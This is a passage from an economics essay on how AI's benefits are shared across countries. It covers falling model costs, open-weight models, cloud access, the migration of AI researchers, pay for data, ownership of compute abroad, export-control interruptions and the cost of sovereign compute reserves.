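As prices fall, more of the value passes to users in every country that can connect. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on one test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. If the Nairobi clinics' cost of four cents a patient fell 13-fold in a year, it would drop to about a third of a cent.

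This is the price of a fixed level of ability. Users who always want the newest model will save much less, because labs charge more for it and it often uses more compute per question. But a model that was good enough for a clinic or a school last year is still good enough, and it gets cheaper as long as labs compete and efficiency improves.

Open-weight models offer another route, because people can use them without the developer's servers. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Among models less than a year old in August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads and US developers for 15.8%. Downloads also shifted towards compressed models, which store their parameters with fewer digits and so fit on smaller machines. The ten most downloaded recent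 models included compressed versions with about half a billion and one billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary laptop or a good phone without a data centre.

The download figures record where a model's developer is, not where its users are, so they can't show which countries benefit. Adoption in China offers a hint. Microsoft's estimate of the share of people there who use AI doubled to about 20% after January 2025, when the Chinese lab DeepSeek became famous for its open-weight model, according to tbreak's *UAE beats the world on AI adoption*. But most of these people probably used DeepSeek's free app, which runs on servers in China, and the leading US labs don't offer their chatbots there. Users whom foreign suppliers don't serve may need domestic compute to use powerful models at all.

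### Users who get less

Buyers in poorer countries can also struggle to get compute when it is scarce. The World Bank describes advanced AI chips in the cloud as expensive and often unavailable to them. Cloud trade statistics seem to support this. In 2023, high-income countries bought 84% of US cloud exports, lower-middle-income countries 2%, and low-income countries almost none. These exports came to only $8.3 billion, about 4% of the three biggest providers' revenue, so the statistics must miss most sales made through foreign subsidiaries. Few of the missing sales are likely to be in low-income countries, but we can't confirm that from these figures.

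Chips installed locally would relieve this shortage only if local customers had priority access. A foreign owner of a server rack in Nairobi can sell computing time to a London bank for whatever the bank will pay, and a Kenyan start-up would have to match that price. A law or contract could reserve some of the time for Kenyans, but the owner would want compensation for the lost income.

Price is a bigger obstacle than location for the poorest users. The World Bank classes a country as low-income if average income is below roughly $1,100 a year, or about $95 a month. It quotes a price of $98 an hour for an Amazon machine with advanced AI chips, which is more than a month's income at that threshold. A standard chatbot subscription is far cheaper at $20 a month, but would still take a fifth of that income. The subscription is also harder to justify on low wages, because someone who earns $30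 an hour recovers the cost by saving 40 minutes a month, while someone who earns $1 an hour has to save 20 hours. Free versions avoid this problem but limit how much people can use them.

Language limits what many users gain from AI, whatever they pay. Microsoft's report cites a benchmark with the same questions in 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, and the performance gap with English has narrowed. The benchmark omits most of the world's languages, including Krio, the most widely spoken language in Sierra Leone. Schools there teach in English, which may help explain why the maths tutor worked. Running a model on a server in Freetown would not improve its Krio, although local compute could help researchers train a better model.

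A country's exporters can also lose more from AI than its users gain. The Philippine outsourcing industry, which runs call centres and back offices for foreign companies, earned about $38 billion in 2024, or roughly 8% of GDP. If AI replaced a fifth of that, the loss would be about 1.6% of GDP, less whatever the workers earned elsewhere. Fan and Nguyen estimate that the time chatbots save is worth an average of 3.4% of GDP across 86 countries, and the figure would be lower where people use AI less. The Philippines could therefore gain or lose overall, and servers in Manila would not change the result much. Microsoft's usage figures can't show such a loss, since people who lose call-centre jobs may well use chatbots to look for new ones.

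## Evidence on talent and data

OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, and one of its largest data centres is about 2,000 kilometres away in Abilene, Texas. Its researchers start training runs and read the results from their desks. If OpenAI moved the chips in Abilene to another country, those researchers would still earn their salaries and pay income tax in California.

Wages in AI research aren't tied to where the chips are. It is harder to tell whether researchers move to be near the chips, which matters because a country that could attract them with a data centre would gain far more than its income from selling electricity.

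### Why researchers cluster

*From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) identifies the institutions behind every paper at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. It concludes that Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco increasingly shape the field.

Researchers and labs put up with San Francisco's high rents partly because researchers there can change employers without moving house and labs can find rare specialists within weeks. Ideas also spread more easily in person. Published papers describe what worked, but people learn which training runs failed, and why, over lunch or from a new colleague. California helps this knowledge spread by limiting non-compete clauses, which stop people from joining a rival.

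Goldfarb and Trefler (2018) note in *AI and International Trade* that companies often set up where researchers already lived. Google's DeepMind was in London because its lead researcher lived there, and it opened an office in Edmonton, Canada, because Richard Sutton did. Uber opened one in Toronto to hire Raquel Urtasun. Not all of these offices lasted, as Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020 and DeepMind closed the Edmonton office in 2023. Urtasun started a self-driving company, Waabi, in Toronto in 2021, so the city still kept the researcher and gained a local firm.

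### Where the researchers are

The newest count, the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026), covers 10,280 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2025, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese report on the findings. Nearly 60% of them took their first degree in China and 13% in the United States. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives comparable figures for 2022. Comparisons with the 2019 figures below are rough because those come from a smaller sample of 675 people, described in Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025).

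| Share of leading researchers | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Based in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Took first degree in China and are based there | 37% of those with Chinese degrees | 57% | 69% |

China has more AI researchers than the United States, but their total pay is probably not higher. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that nearly half of China's AI researchers are still in education, against about 30% in the West. If those proportions held among the NeurIPS authors, about 21% of them would have jobs in China and 24% in the United States.

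Most of the change comes from people who never left China. Sheehan and Zhuang followed up on the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who had studied in China and worked at US institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions and only ten had moved to Chinese ones.

The Hoover Institution seems to find the opposite in its June 2026 study of the 356 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's main papers, in which 70.3% of those who had worked in more than one country ended up in China. But anyone who writes papers for a Chinese company is likely to be in China, so this sample can't show how many researchers return. The study's more useful finding is that 53.5% of the researchers with known careers had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions.

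China has had much less success recruiting foreign researchers, despite a new visa for scientists and generous grants. For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one had moved the other way, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

### What researchers earn

Goldfarb and Trefler wrote in 2018 that the best-known AI researchers often earned millions or tens of millions of dollars. Much of that pay now comes as shares. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's pay in shares averaged about $1.5 million per employee, and in October its current and former staff sold $6.6 billion of shares to investors. If all the sellers lived in California and paid 10% state tax on the proceeds, the state would have collected $660 million, equal to 13 years of Virginia-style equipment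 tax on a 100 MW data centre.

Anthropic's accounts also allow a rough estimate of its share pay. The gap between its operating and adjusted margins in the third quarter of 2026 was worth about $3.1 billion. Donation matching made up $2 billion of that, so share pay was probably around $1 billion, or 6 cents of each dollar of revenue. The data centre's electricity and other running costs took 3 cents in the earlier split of that dollar. Staff also receive cash salaries, which the company doesn't list separately.

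The countries that educated these people mostly don't share in this. In 2022 only about a fifth of leading researchers with Indian first degrees worked in India. India still had the largest net outflow in 2025 among the countries in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which leaves out China. The rolling average was about 17 people, apparently per month, or some 200 a year. That is tiny next to the 50,460 AI authors and inventors the report counts in India, but the lost tax is not small if the few who leave would have earned millions.

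### Do chips keep researchers at home?

The United States' net inflow of AI researchers fell from 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025 on Stanford HAI's rolling average, although the country has more than ten times as many data centres as any other. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Tighter immigration rules are the most obvious explanation for the fall, and the inflow might have fallen further without the growth in computing capacity. But any attraction local compute had for researchers was too weak to offset the visa problem.

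China kept more of its graduates over the same years, although Sheehan and Zhuang note that the United States has a major edge in advanced chips. In The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), Damien Ma, who co-wrote the Carnegie study, describes a push and a pull, and credits the pull to companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. These companies need compute, so keeping researchers requires some access to chips. This is a much weaker claim than that more chips at home bring more researchers.

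The Gulf states look like the best case for the stronger claim. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) gained researchers in 2025, and Praas and colleagues single out Abu Dhabi's AI university, founded in 2019. But the UAE's gain on the Stanford measure, 2.6, was the same as Spain's, and Spain isn't one of Europe's main compute hosts. The UAE also built the university and the data centres as part of one national push, so nobody can tell from these figures whether researchers came for the compute or the salaries.

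National computing programmes are too new to show whether domestic compute affects talent flows. Canada announced C$2 billion for domestic AI compute in 2024 and had a net talent outflow of 7.1 in 2025, but most of that money could not have bought any compute by then.

I expect the location of compute to have a small effect on talent at most, because researchers can use chips remotely. The World Bank calls compute highly tradable across borders. A Kenyan university with a grant for cloud time in Frankfurt can run the same experiments as one with its own machine room, unless the data can't leave Kenya or a foreign government blocks the sale.

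### When backing local researchers pays

Governments could still gain by training researchers and subsidising their employers. Goldfarb and Trefler set out when that works, starting from a simple production function:

*a firm's output = Q^α × F(its labour, its capital)*

Q is the industry's output, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how much firms learn from one another. If firms learn only from others in their own country, Q is national output. With an α of 0.1, a country whose AI industry is ten times larger than another's would then be about 26% more productive (10 to the power 0.1 is 1.26), which exceeds the 12–20% spread in Lokshin's production costs for compute. If firms learn equally from everyone, Q is world output and the larger country has no advantage. A subsidy then helps the whole world and gives the country that pays for it no extra benefit.

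The argument also depends on profits lasting. If new firms can enter freely, they compete the profits away and the subsidy only increases the number of firms. It also depends on other governments not retaliating, which is a strong assumption given the tariff threats over digital services taxes.

Goldfarb and Trefler attributed lasting profits to data. The error in a statistical estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes four times the data, and a company with billions of searches gains little from more data except on rare queries. If Microsoft has seen a query twice and Google a hundred times, Google answers it better, attracts more users and collects still more data, a cycle that a newcomer can't easily break.

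This part of the argument is out of date. OpenAI and Anthropic had no search engine or social network, and they built leading models largely from text that others could also collect. Goldfarb and Trefler also treated staff as the main fixed cost because firms could rent hardware, but Anthropic now spends more on compute than on everything else combined. The main barrier to entry today is the cost of chips.

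The evidence on whether knowledge stays local is mixed. Azoulay and colleagues (2010) studied what happens to a field when a star scientist dies and concluded that spillovers follow the boundaries of a research field more than physical distance, though Goldfarb and Trefler cite the study as a sign of local spillovers. Stanford HAI finds that most citations of AI patents come from the same country, which suggests local learning, although inventors may simply know the patents filed at home.

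ResNet, a method for training very deep neural networks, is evidence on the other side. Kaiming He and colleagues developed it at Microsoft's research lab in Beijing and published it. According to 凤凰网, their paper is the most cited of this century, and its core idea is in almost every generative AI model. Beijing paid for some of He's education, but he now works at MIT and Google DeepMind, and companies around the world use the method.

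Canada took the advice to train many researchers. It has 76 AI authors and inventors per 100,000 people, compared with 65 in the United States. But of the notable models that Stanford HAI counted in 2025, Canada produced one and the United States produced 50, which is six times as many per person. Goldfarb and Trefler had worried that the graduates would leave, and pointed to Singapore, which makes some students repay their loans if they don't work there for a minimum time.

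### Who gets paid for data

A dataset can be in two places at once. A hospital that sells a copy of its scans still has them, and the buyer could pass them on. The law firm Mayer Brown makes this point in *AI Training Data And Transfer Pricing* (2026) and adds that data may still lose value as it goes stale. Once several people hold the same data, competition pushes its price towards the cost of copying it, which is almost nothing, so data earns money only if law or secrecy keeps copies scarce.

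The people whom data describes usually don't control access to it. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google would pay Reddit, a discussion site, about $60 million a year for its users' posts. The money went to Reddit, which controlled access to the posts, and amounted to less than a dollar a year for each of its roughly 73 million daily users.

People who label data get wages. Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* in January 2023 that Sama, an outsourcing company, paid Kenyan workers between about $1.32 and $2 an hour to label violent and abusive text for OpenAI. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also covered managers, benefits and buildings. The contracts were worth about $200,000 in all, roughly what OpenAI took in every three minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

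The comparison doesn't explain the wage. Many people could do this work, so Sama could hire them at close to what other jobs in Nairobi paid. Labelling work that few people can do pays far more. Mercor, a US company that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to train AI, said in October 2025 that these experts earned over $85 an hour on average. Even so, the largest sums go to the owners of the labelling companies. Meta invested $14.3 billion in one such company, Scale AI, in 2025.

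Copyright law has helped authors win more. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026). It covers nearly half a million books, at about $3,000 each before legal fees. The settlement is about 2% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate, and less than the company set aside that quarter to match its employees' donations.

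The settlement was also a payment for piracy rather than for training. The judge had ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Buying one second-hand copy of each book at $10 would have cost about $5 million. Few foreign authors benefit, because the settlement covers only books registered with the US Copyright Office.

### Does keeping data at home bring in money?

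Data-localisation laws aim to make data scarce by requiring companies to keep it in the country. Goldfarb and Trefler argue that this could favour local firms, since foreign AI experts may not get access to the data. However, a model trained on one country's data is worse because it has less to learn from. That trade-off may suit China, whose domestic market is enormous, but it looks much worse for Kenya or Canada.

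Trefler later tested part of this with Sun. Their paper, *The Impact of AI and Cross-Border Data Regulation on International Trade* (2023), estimated that adding AI to an app raises its number of foreign users by 2.67 log points, or about 14-fold. The effect is half as large where users live in countries with strong restrictions on data flows. If the halving applies to the log points, the increase in those countries is about fourfold. Most of these countries are autocracies, which may deter foreign apps in other ways, so the data rules probably don't explain the whole difference. Still, the result suggests that local users lose out by getting less use out of foreign AI.

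Data localisation laws seem to bring servers to some countries, though Kässi and Lehdonvirta found no sign of this in poorer ones. Foreign-owned servers bring the host country little income, apart from any tax they give it the right to collect. Localisation may even lower the price a country gets for its data.

Mayer Brown explains how the tax treatment of data used to train AI can depend on whether the data leaves the country. Suppose a US company wants to train a model on data that its European subsidiary holds. If the subsidiary sends a copy, tax officials may treat the deal as a transfer of valuable property, and can reopen the price later if the model turns out to be very profitable. If privacy law keeps the data in Europe, the company has to train the model on the subsidiary's servers and send only the results of the training back to the US. That looks more like a computing service,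 and tax officials often expect services to earn thin margins. On $10 million of costs, a 7% mark-up would give the subsidiary $700,000 of profit, and a 25% tax would raise $175,000, though the data might be worth many times that.

Estimates of the wider cost of localisation rules are old and depend heavily on assumptions. A 2014 simulation by the European Centre for International Political Economy, a think tank that favours free trade, put the loss in Indonesia at 0.5% of GDP, or about $7 billion a year at the economy's current size. To make up for it, residents would need the local income from some 35,000 foreign-owned racks, or about 50 sites of 100 MW. Even if the simulation overstates the loss tenfold, they would need about five such sites, which is a lot to expect a privacy law to attract.

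A government that wants to make money from data would do better to control access to it than to keep it at home. There are other good reasons to keep some data at home, such as protecting medical records from foreign courts. Ontario, for example, holds health records on 14 million people, and could charge each developer that trains on them without giving anyone a copy. The servers could be anywhere that Ontario's contracts and courts can reach. Charging local firms less would subsidize them, and Goldfarb and Trefler compare the dispute this would probably cause to the long one between Canada and the United States over timber from public land.

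### Talent against data

Researchers have a far stronger claim on AI's income than the people who supply its data. Anthropic's staff probably received about $1 billion in shares in one quarter, two-thirds of the one-time payment to the owners of half a million books. Labs that underpay leading researchers lose them to rivals, but they have no reason to pay again for a book they have already copied unless a court makes them.

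A country loses an engineer's work and taxes when the engineer moves to San Francisco, but it keeps its farming records and language recordings when a company copies them. A local university can still train its own model on the same data, using chips it rents from abroad.

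## Ownership and legal control of compute abroad

A university that trains a model on chips rented from abroad depends on the company that runs them and on every government that can give that company orders. Using chips at home should reduce this dependence, but if a foreign company runs them, its home government can still give it orders.

### Where the AI chips are

Governments treat AI compute as a strategic asset but don't systematically track where it is, according to the OECD's *The geography of AI compute*. Researchers have therefore counted it themselves.

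Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, of the University of Oxford, recorded which AI chips nine large providers had in each of their cloud regions. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports their results. The OECD tried a similar method on six providers in 2023. Both counts separate countries with chips good enough for training from those with only chips suited to inference.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* instead describes finding individual data centres through news reports, permits and satellite images. Epoch AI's staff count the cooling units outside each building, estimate how much heat these can remove, and from that estimate how much power the machines inside draw. They then use the chip models the owner has recently bought to infer the number of chips. Where they could check the cooling estimates against another figure, the estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure.

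| Count | What it measures | Result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford census | Cloud regions with AI chips | 132 regions in 33 countries; training chips in 24, only inference chips in nine | The number of chips; private and government machines |
| OECD pilot, 2023 | The same, for OECD members | Training chips in 13 of 38 members, only inference chips in four, none in 21 | The same |
| Epoch AI's sites, December 2026 | Power and chips at large AI data centres | 96 sites, mostly in the United States, with 15.1 gigawatts (GW) of computing equipment | About half of the world's AI compute, especially small sites |
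| Epoch AI's clusters, May 2025 | Performance of known groups of AI chips | United States about 75%, China 15% | Machines that nobody has reported |

The Oxford and OECD counts show where customers can rent AI chips but not how many there are, because they count each cloud region once, whether it holds a thousand chips or a hundred thousand. Sources also disagree about Italy. The World Bank names it among Europe's main hosts of computing power, while Phillips-Robins and colleagues list it with Australia and South Korea as having no large, publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation. Italy's supercomputers probably explain the difference.

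Estimates for China vary the most. *Compute Forecast*, part of the Europe 2031 scenario, puts China's share of world AI compute at about 11% by electricity use but 5% by performance, because Chinese chips deliver less performance per watt. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The share located in the United States is similar, because these companies build mostly at home. Counting compute by owner instead of by location therefore changes the American share little, but it greatly changes the share of almost every other country.

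### Who runs the chips

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) draws on public reports of 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion. US companies operate 18% of the projects, but these account for 48% of the investment value. Among projects described as for AI, US companies' share of the value is 56%. Projects operated by Chinese companies account for 5% of the total value, and those operated by domestic companies in other countries account for 11%.

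The researchers could not identify the operators of projects worth 36% of the total. The American share would be 48% if none of these projects had a US operator and 84% if all of them did. Excluding these projects from the total puts the American share at 75%.

The sample also undercounts Chinese operators, because China publishes little about its data centres. The researchers began by asking an AI search tool whether each country had "sovereign compute projects", which probably turned up more state-backed projects and fewer ordinary commercial ones. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the building or sold the cloud service, so Equinix, which mostly rents space to customers with their own servers, counts the same as Amazon, which owns the servers. The data end in 2024, before the largest deals in the Gulf.

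International law lets a government regulate activity on its territory and the conduct of its own companies abroad. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American providers to hand over data they control in response to a valid US order, even if they store the data abroad. A German hospital that keeps its records on an American company's server in Frankfurt is therefore exposed to both German and US law.

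Hawkins and colleagues set a stricter standard, counting a country as fully sovereign only if the chips are on its soil and a domestically owned company runs them. In their census, which leaves out most small local providers, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries meet that standard. The ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) says that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work.

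Governments that try to reduce their dependence on foreign compute suppliers often end up buying from the same companies. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an index of national AI projects in which about 70% have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. US companies also sell "sovereign" versions of their products, which offer more local control over data and machines. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* concludes that these often rearrange dependence on foreign suppliers rather than end it. According to Tech Policy Press's *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?*, the European Union's draft cloud law sets four levels of sovereignty, each with different requirements for European ownership and location. Including ownership makes sense because a server's location doesn't determine who controls it.

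### What hosts have bargained for

Some governments have used their sites, energy or money to get more than rent. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has gone furthest. In May 2025 it agreed with the United States on a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, which the local AI company G42 would build and run with American partners. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* requires the campus to meet US security standards. The UAE also accepted limits on its cooperation with China, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

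In return, the US government planned to approve exports of up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025) reports that the UAE promised to match the value of the chips with investment in the United States. The chips came slowly. According to Soliman's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2026), the first licences left out G42, which received one for up to 35,000 chips in November 2025. The first batch had arrived by May 2026, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* reports that the United States has since dropped the licence requirement for G42 and the UAE government.

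On 8 December 2026, G42's data-centre company announced that it had finished the first two buildings of the UAE-US AI campus. They will provide 200 megawatts, or 4% of the campus's planned capacity. According to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*, the buildings are now entering commissioning, the testing stage before a site opens. Three weeks earlier, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* listed no working compute there. Epoch AI estimates that G42 will own the chips and OpenAI will use them.

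If G42 owns the chips, the UAE will earn the owner's profit as well as the host's income. The 200 MW would power about 1,300 of the racks in the earlier example, at about 150 kilowatts each. If OpenAI pays $3.3 million a year per rack, half the lowest list price, the owner makes about $2.6 billion a year and local suppliers receive about $250 million. The real contract is private, and some of G42's profit belongs to foreign shareholders such as Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in 2024. Still, roughly nine-tenths of the combined income in this example comes from owning the chips, and G42 would earn much the same if it owned them in Texas.

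The UAE's promise to invest in the United States costs less than it seems to, because the UAE owns what it buys there. Epoch AI estimates that servers and networks cost $26 billion per gigawatt, so matching one gigawatt of equipment would mean investing about another $26 billion. If that money earned one percentage point less than it would have elsewhere, the promise would cost $260 million a year.

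Abu Dhabi's investment fund MGX also owns shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Middle East AI News' *New US-UAE agreement sure to accelerate G42's US plans*. MGX and partners including BlackRock and Microsoft bought the Texas company Aligned Data Centers for $40 billion. Gulf funds are reportedly discussing an OpenAI funding round of $20–30 billion (Lee 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). These stakes could pay the UAE more than the campus does, but many investors without a data centre hold shares in the same labs. The campus may have helped the funds get access, though the public terms don't tie the shares to hosting.

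Saudi Arabia has copied the ownership part of this model. Its state-owned company Humain has a US licence for up to 35,000 chips and plans 2,200 MW of data centres. As of September 2026, Humain and its partner DataVolt had only just begun building the first 100 MW of a 1,500 MW campus on the Red Sea, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026).

Malaysia has built much more compute but owns less of it. The DayOne campus in Johor has 473 MW of computing equipment, making it the fifth largest AI site that Epoch AI tracks. DayOne is a Singapore-based company that grew out of a Chinese data-centre operator. Malaysia offered tax allowances and land and power next to Singapore, and mainly gets the same benefits as any other host of foreign-owned machines. Since July 2025, it has also required exporters to get a permit before sending advanced US chips on to other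 countries, after US officials worried that some were reaching China.

India shows that a country can host one of the new chip owners. G42 has announced a supercomputer there, and Woodward and Rogoyski list the UAE as its source of finance. In June 2026, *The Geography and Geopolitics of Hyperscale* (Heyes, 2026) still described the supercomputer as only announced. India offers a large market and gives foreign cloud companies a long tax holiday on their sales abroad.

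### Bargaining after the money is spent

A host country's bargaining power can grow after a foreign company invests, a pattern the economist Raymond Vernon called the obsolescing bargain in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Before a mining company invests, it can choose among countries, so the host offers low taxes and few conditions. Once the company has sunk its shafts, it can't take them elsewhere. The risk that the mine would fail has gone, local staff have learned to run it, and the government can demand a larger share. Saudi Arabia bought a quarter of Aramco, the American-owned company that ran its oil fields, in 1973, and owned all of it by 1980.

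*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares today's AI policies with the fight for control of oil. Some data-centre hosts have made similar moves on a small scale. Prince William County in Virginia, for example, raised its tax on computers after many sites had opened. But chips give a host much less leverage than an oil field does.

AI servers lose their value quickly. Epoch AI estimates that one gigawatt of computing equipment costs $38 billion, made up of $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for buildings, land and power connections. If the servers last four years, the owner must then decide whether to spend another $26 billion in the same country. A government that seized the site would hold ageing machines. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record computing capacity of a single site has been doubling every seven months. At that rate, a site that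 sets the record today would have an eighth of the record capacity in 21 months. The owner can also ship servers out of the country, unlike a mine.

Seized chips would also be less useful without their operator, which holds the passwords and the models and can delete both from abroad. Engineers could set up the machines again and run an open-weight model on them, but they would need Nvidia's software and spare parts. The government would also need a US licence to buy the next generation of chips, and would be unlikely to get one after seizing American property.

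The owner can't move the building or its grid connection. For a 100 MW site, these cost about $1.2 billion, or $100 million a year over twelve years. As long as building elsewhere costs that much, a host could in principle raise its charges by up to $100 million a year, about twice the Virginia-style equipment tax, before the owner would gain by leaving. While grid connections are scarce, the owner also wants to avoid the delay of starting again. The host could use this power to raise taxes moderately, but hyperscalers might then put their next site in a country with steadier terms.

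### When access stops

The main non-financial argument for local compute is that nobody abroad can switch it off. Several recent interruptions show how far this holds.

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Anthropic couldn't separate foreign from American users at short notice, so it withdrew both models for everyone. International access to Fable returned on 1 July, with tighter safeguards. Mythos went only to approved American institutions and some trusted partners. Legal commentators described the order as the first use of export controls against access to a running model.

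Local chips wouldn't have kept either model available. The order applied to the supplier, so customers who used the models through large cloud platforms lost them at the same time. A copy of Fable serving Kenyan users would have needed the same licence whether it ran in Nairobi or Virginia. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the wider system in October 2026 as de facto licensing of AI models.

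Users who had downloaded the weights of an open-weight model could have kept working, on chips at home or on rented chips in a third country. Open-weight models are now good enough for a lot of this work. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and British and American government testers compared it with the best closed models on a simulated attack on a company network. Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the leading American models completed 28.5. This protection still depends partly on governments, since the United States was reported to be considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend keeping a copy of the weights and the machines to run them, rather than relying on a download site.

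China's own plans could favour users without local chips. As AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), China has proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers deploying a restricted Chinese model on servers abroad but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. A Malaysian company could use a restricted model hosted in China without a licence, but a Malaysian data centre would need one to run the model itself. Models that are already public are exempt, so access to the weights again matters more than access to servers.

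Limits on chip exports affect countries that want to host compute much more than countries that only use AI. In January 2025, a US rule gave eighteen close allies easy access to chips, capped exports to most other countries, and allowed almost none to countries under arms embargoes. The next administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect. Installed chips would have kept running under the rule, so a host with a large stock would have had a few years before it fell behind. A country that rented its computing abroad had no chip imports to lose. By Microsoft's figures, UAE residents were already the world's heaviest users of AI when the new campus in Abu Dhabi still had no working chips.

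China is the exception because it can make its own chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a 170 MW site in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei chips and has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. Epoch AI expects the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi to provide the equivalent of 253,000 H100s, or about 2.7 times as much per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* also calls the Chinese alternatives to Nvidia's software bug-prone and poorly documented. For China, these drawbacks are worth accepting to have chips that Washington can't withhold. Most countries have no chip industry, so buying Chinese chips would only replace an American supplier with a Chinese one.

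War can disable local chips. In March 2026, Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and Amazon's services there were still disrupted in September, according to Stan (2026) in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*. Iran later named the new Abu Dhabi campus as a target. The UAE now reportedly plans to replace that single large campus with smaller sites around the country, some underground. Users who had a copy of their data and a contract abroad were better protected than those who kept everything at home.

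The West African cable failure of March 2024 is the only case here in which the location of the chips would have been enough to protect users. Damage to four undersea cables near Côte d'Ivoire disrupted internet access across the region. Servers inside an affected country would have stayed reachable there as long as the country's own network worked, whoever owned them.

### What the insurance is worth

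Protection against a foreign government requires a local site, an operator that the foreign government can't give orders to, a model the country already holds, and staff who can run the site and the model. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that such a system for government and essential services would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting a model to a national language costs a few million more.

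Twenty of the racks in the earlier example would cost $90 million to install, or about $26 million a year with running costs and a four-year life. If a country kept them idle as a reserve and expected one cut-off every ten years, they would pay off only if each cut-off would otherwise cost the country more than $260 million.

The June 2026 interruption lasted 19 days. Fan and Nguyen valued the time chatbots save at 3.4% of GDP, which is about $180 million over 19 days for a country with a GDP of $100 billion. A repeat would probably cost less, because that figure assumes every AI service stopped and nothing replaced it, whereas in June one company withdrew two models and its customers could turn to its rivals.

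Losing all foreign AI for six months would be far worse, costing the same country $1.7 billion. If the twenty racks could replace a tenth of the lost value, the reserve would break even at a yearly risk of such a loss of about 15%. It would break even at much lower risks if officials saved the racks for hospitals, power companies and other users whose work matters most. These figures leave out national security, the main reason many governments want the machines.

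A government could also cut the cost sharply by renting out the reserve's racks in normal times, with a clause that lets it take them back in an emergency. Rent of about $1.5 million a year per rack would cover the full cost, including interest, and recent rents have been several times higher. But customers would want a discount for the clause, and rents may fall before the chips wear out, so the reserve could still cost up to $26 million a year, plus interest.

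Foreign-owned racks provide this insurance only if the contract reserves time on them, and even then a foreign operator may have to obey its own government first. Forcing companies to build locally is a poor substitute in small countries because, as Heyes points out, the cost may drive investors away.

Europe 2031 predicts more broadly that foreign governments will hesitate to restrict a continent's access to models if that continent owns a meaningful share of the world's AI compute. There is little evidence for this yet. The June order at first made no exceptions for allies, whatever chips they hosted, but no ally then had a large enough share to test the idea.

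Small countries could share the cost. *Programmable Sovereignty* proposes a small pooled stock of compute, enough to make dependence on the big suppliers reversible. If ten countries split the cost of the twenty racks, each would pay $2.6 million a year. But one country would have to host the racks, and the other nine would rely on it to keep the machines running in a crisis.

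## Placing compute as a way to share AI's benefits

Some proposals go well beyond an emergency pool of twenty racks and would have rich countries or AI companies make compute available to poorer countries in normal times, so that those countries receive more of AI's gains. Rich countries and AI companies could also share things other than compute. Dennis and colleagues sort the options into three routes, which follow the order in which companies build AI, sell it and earn money from it.

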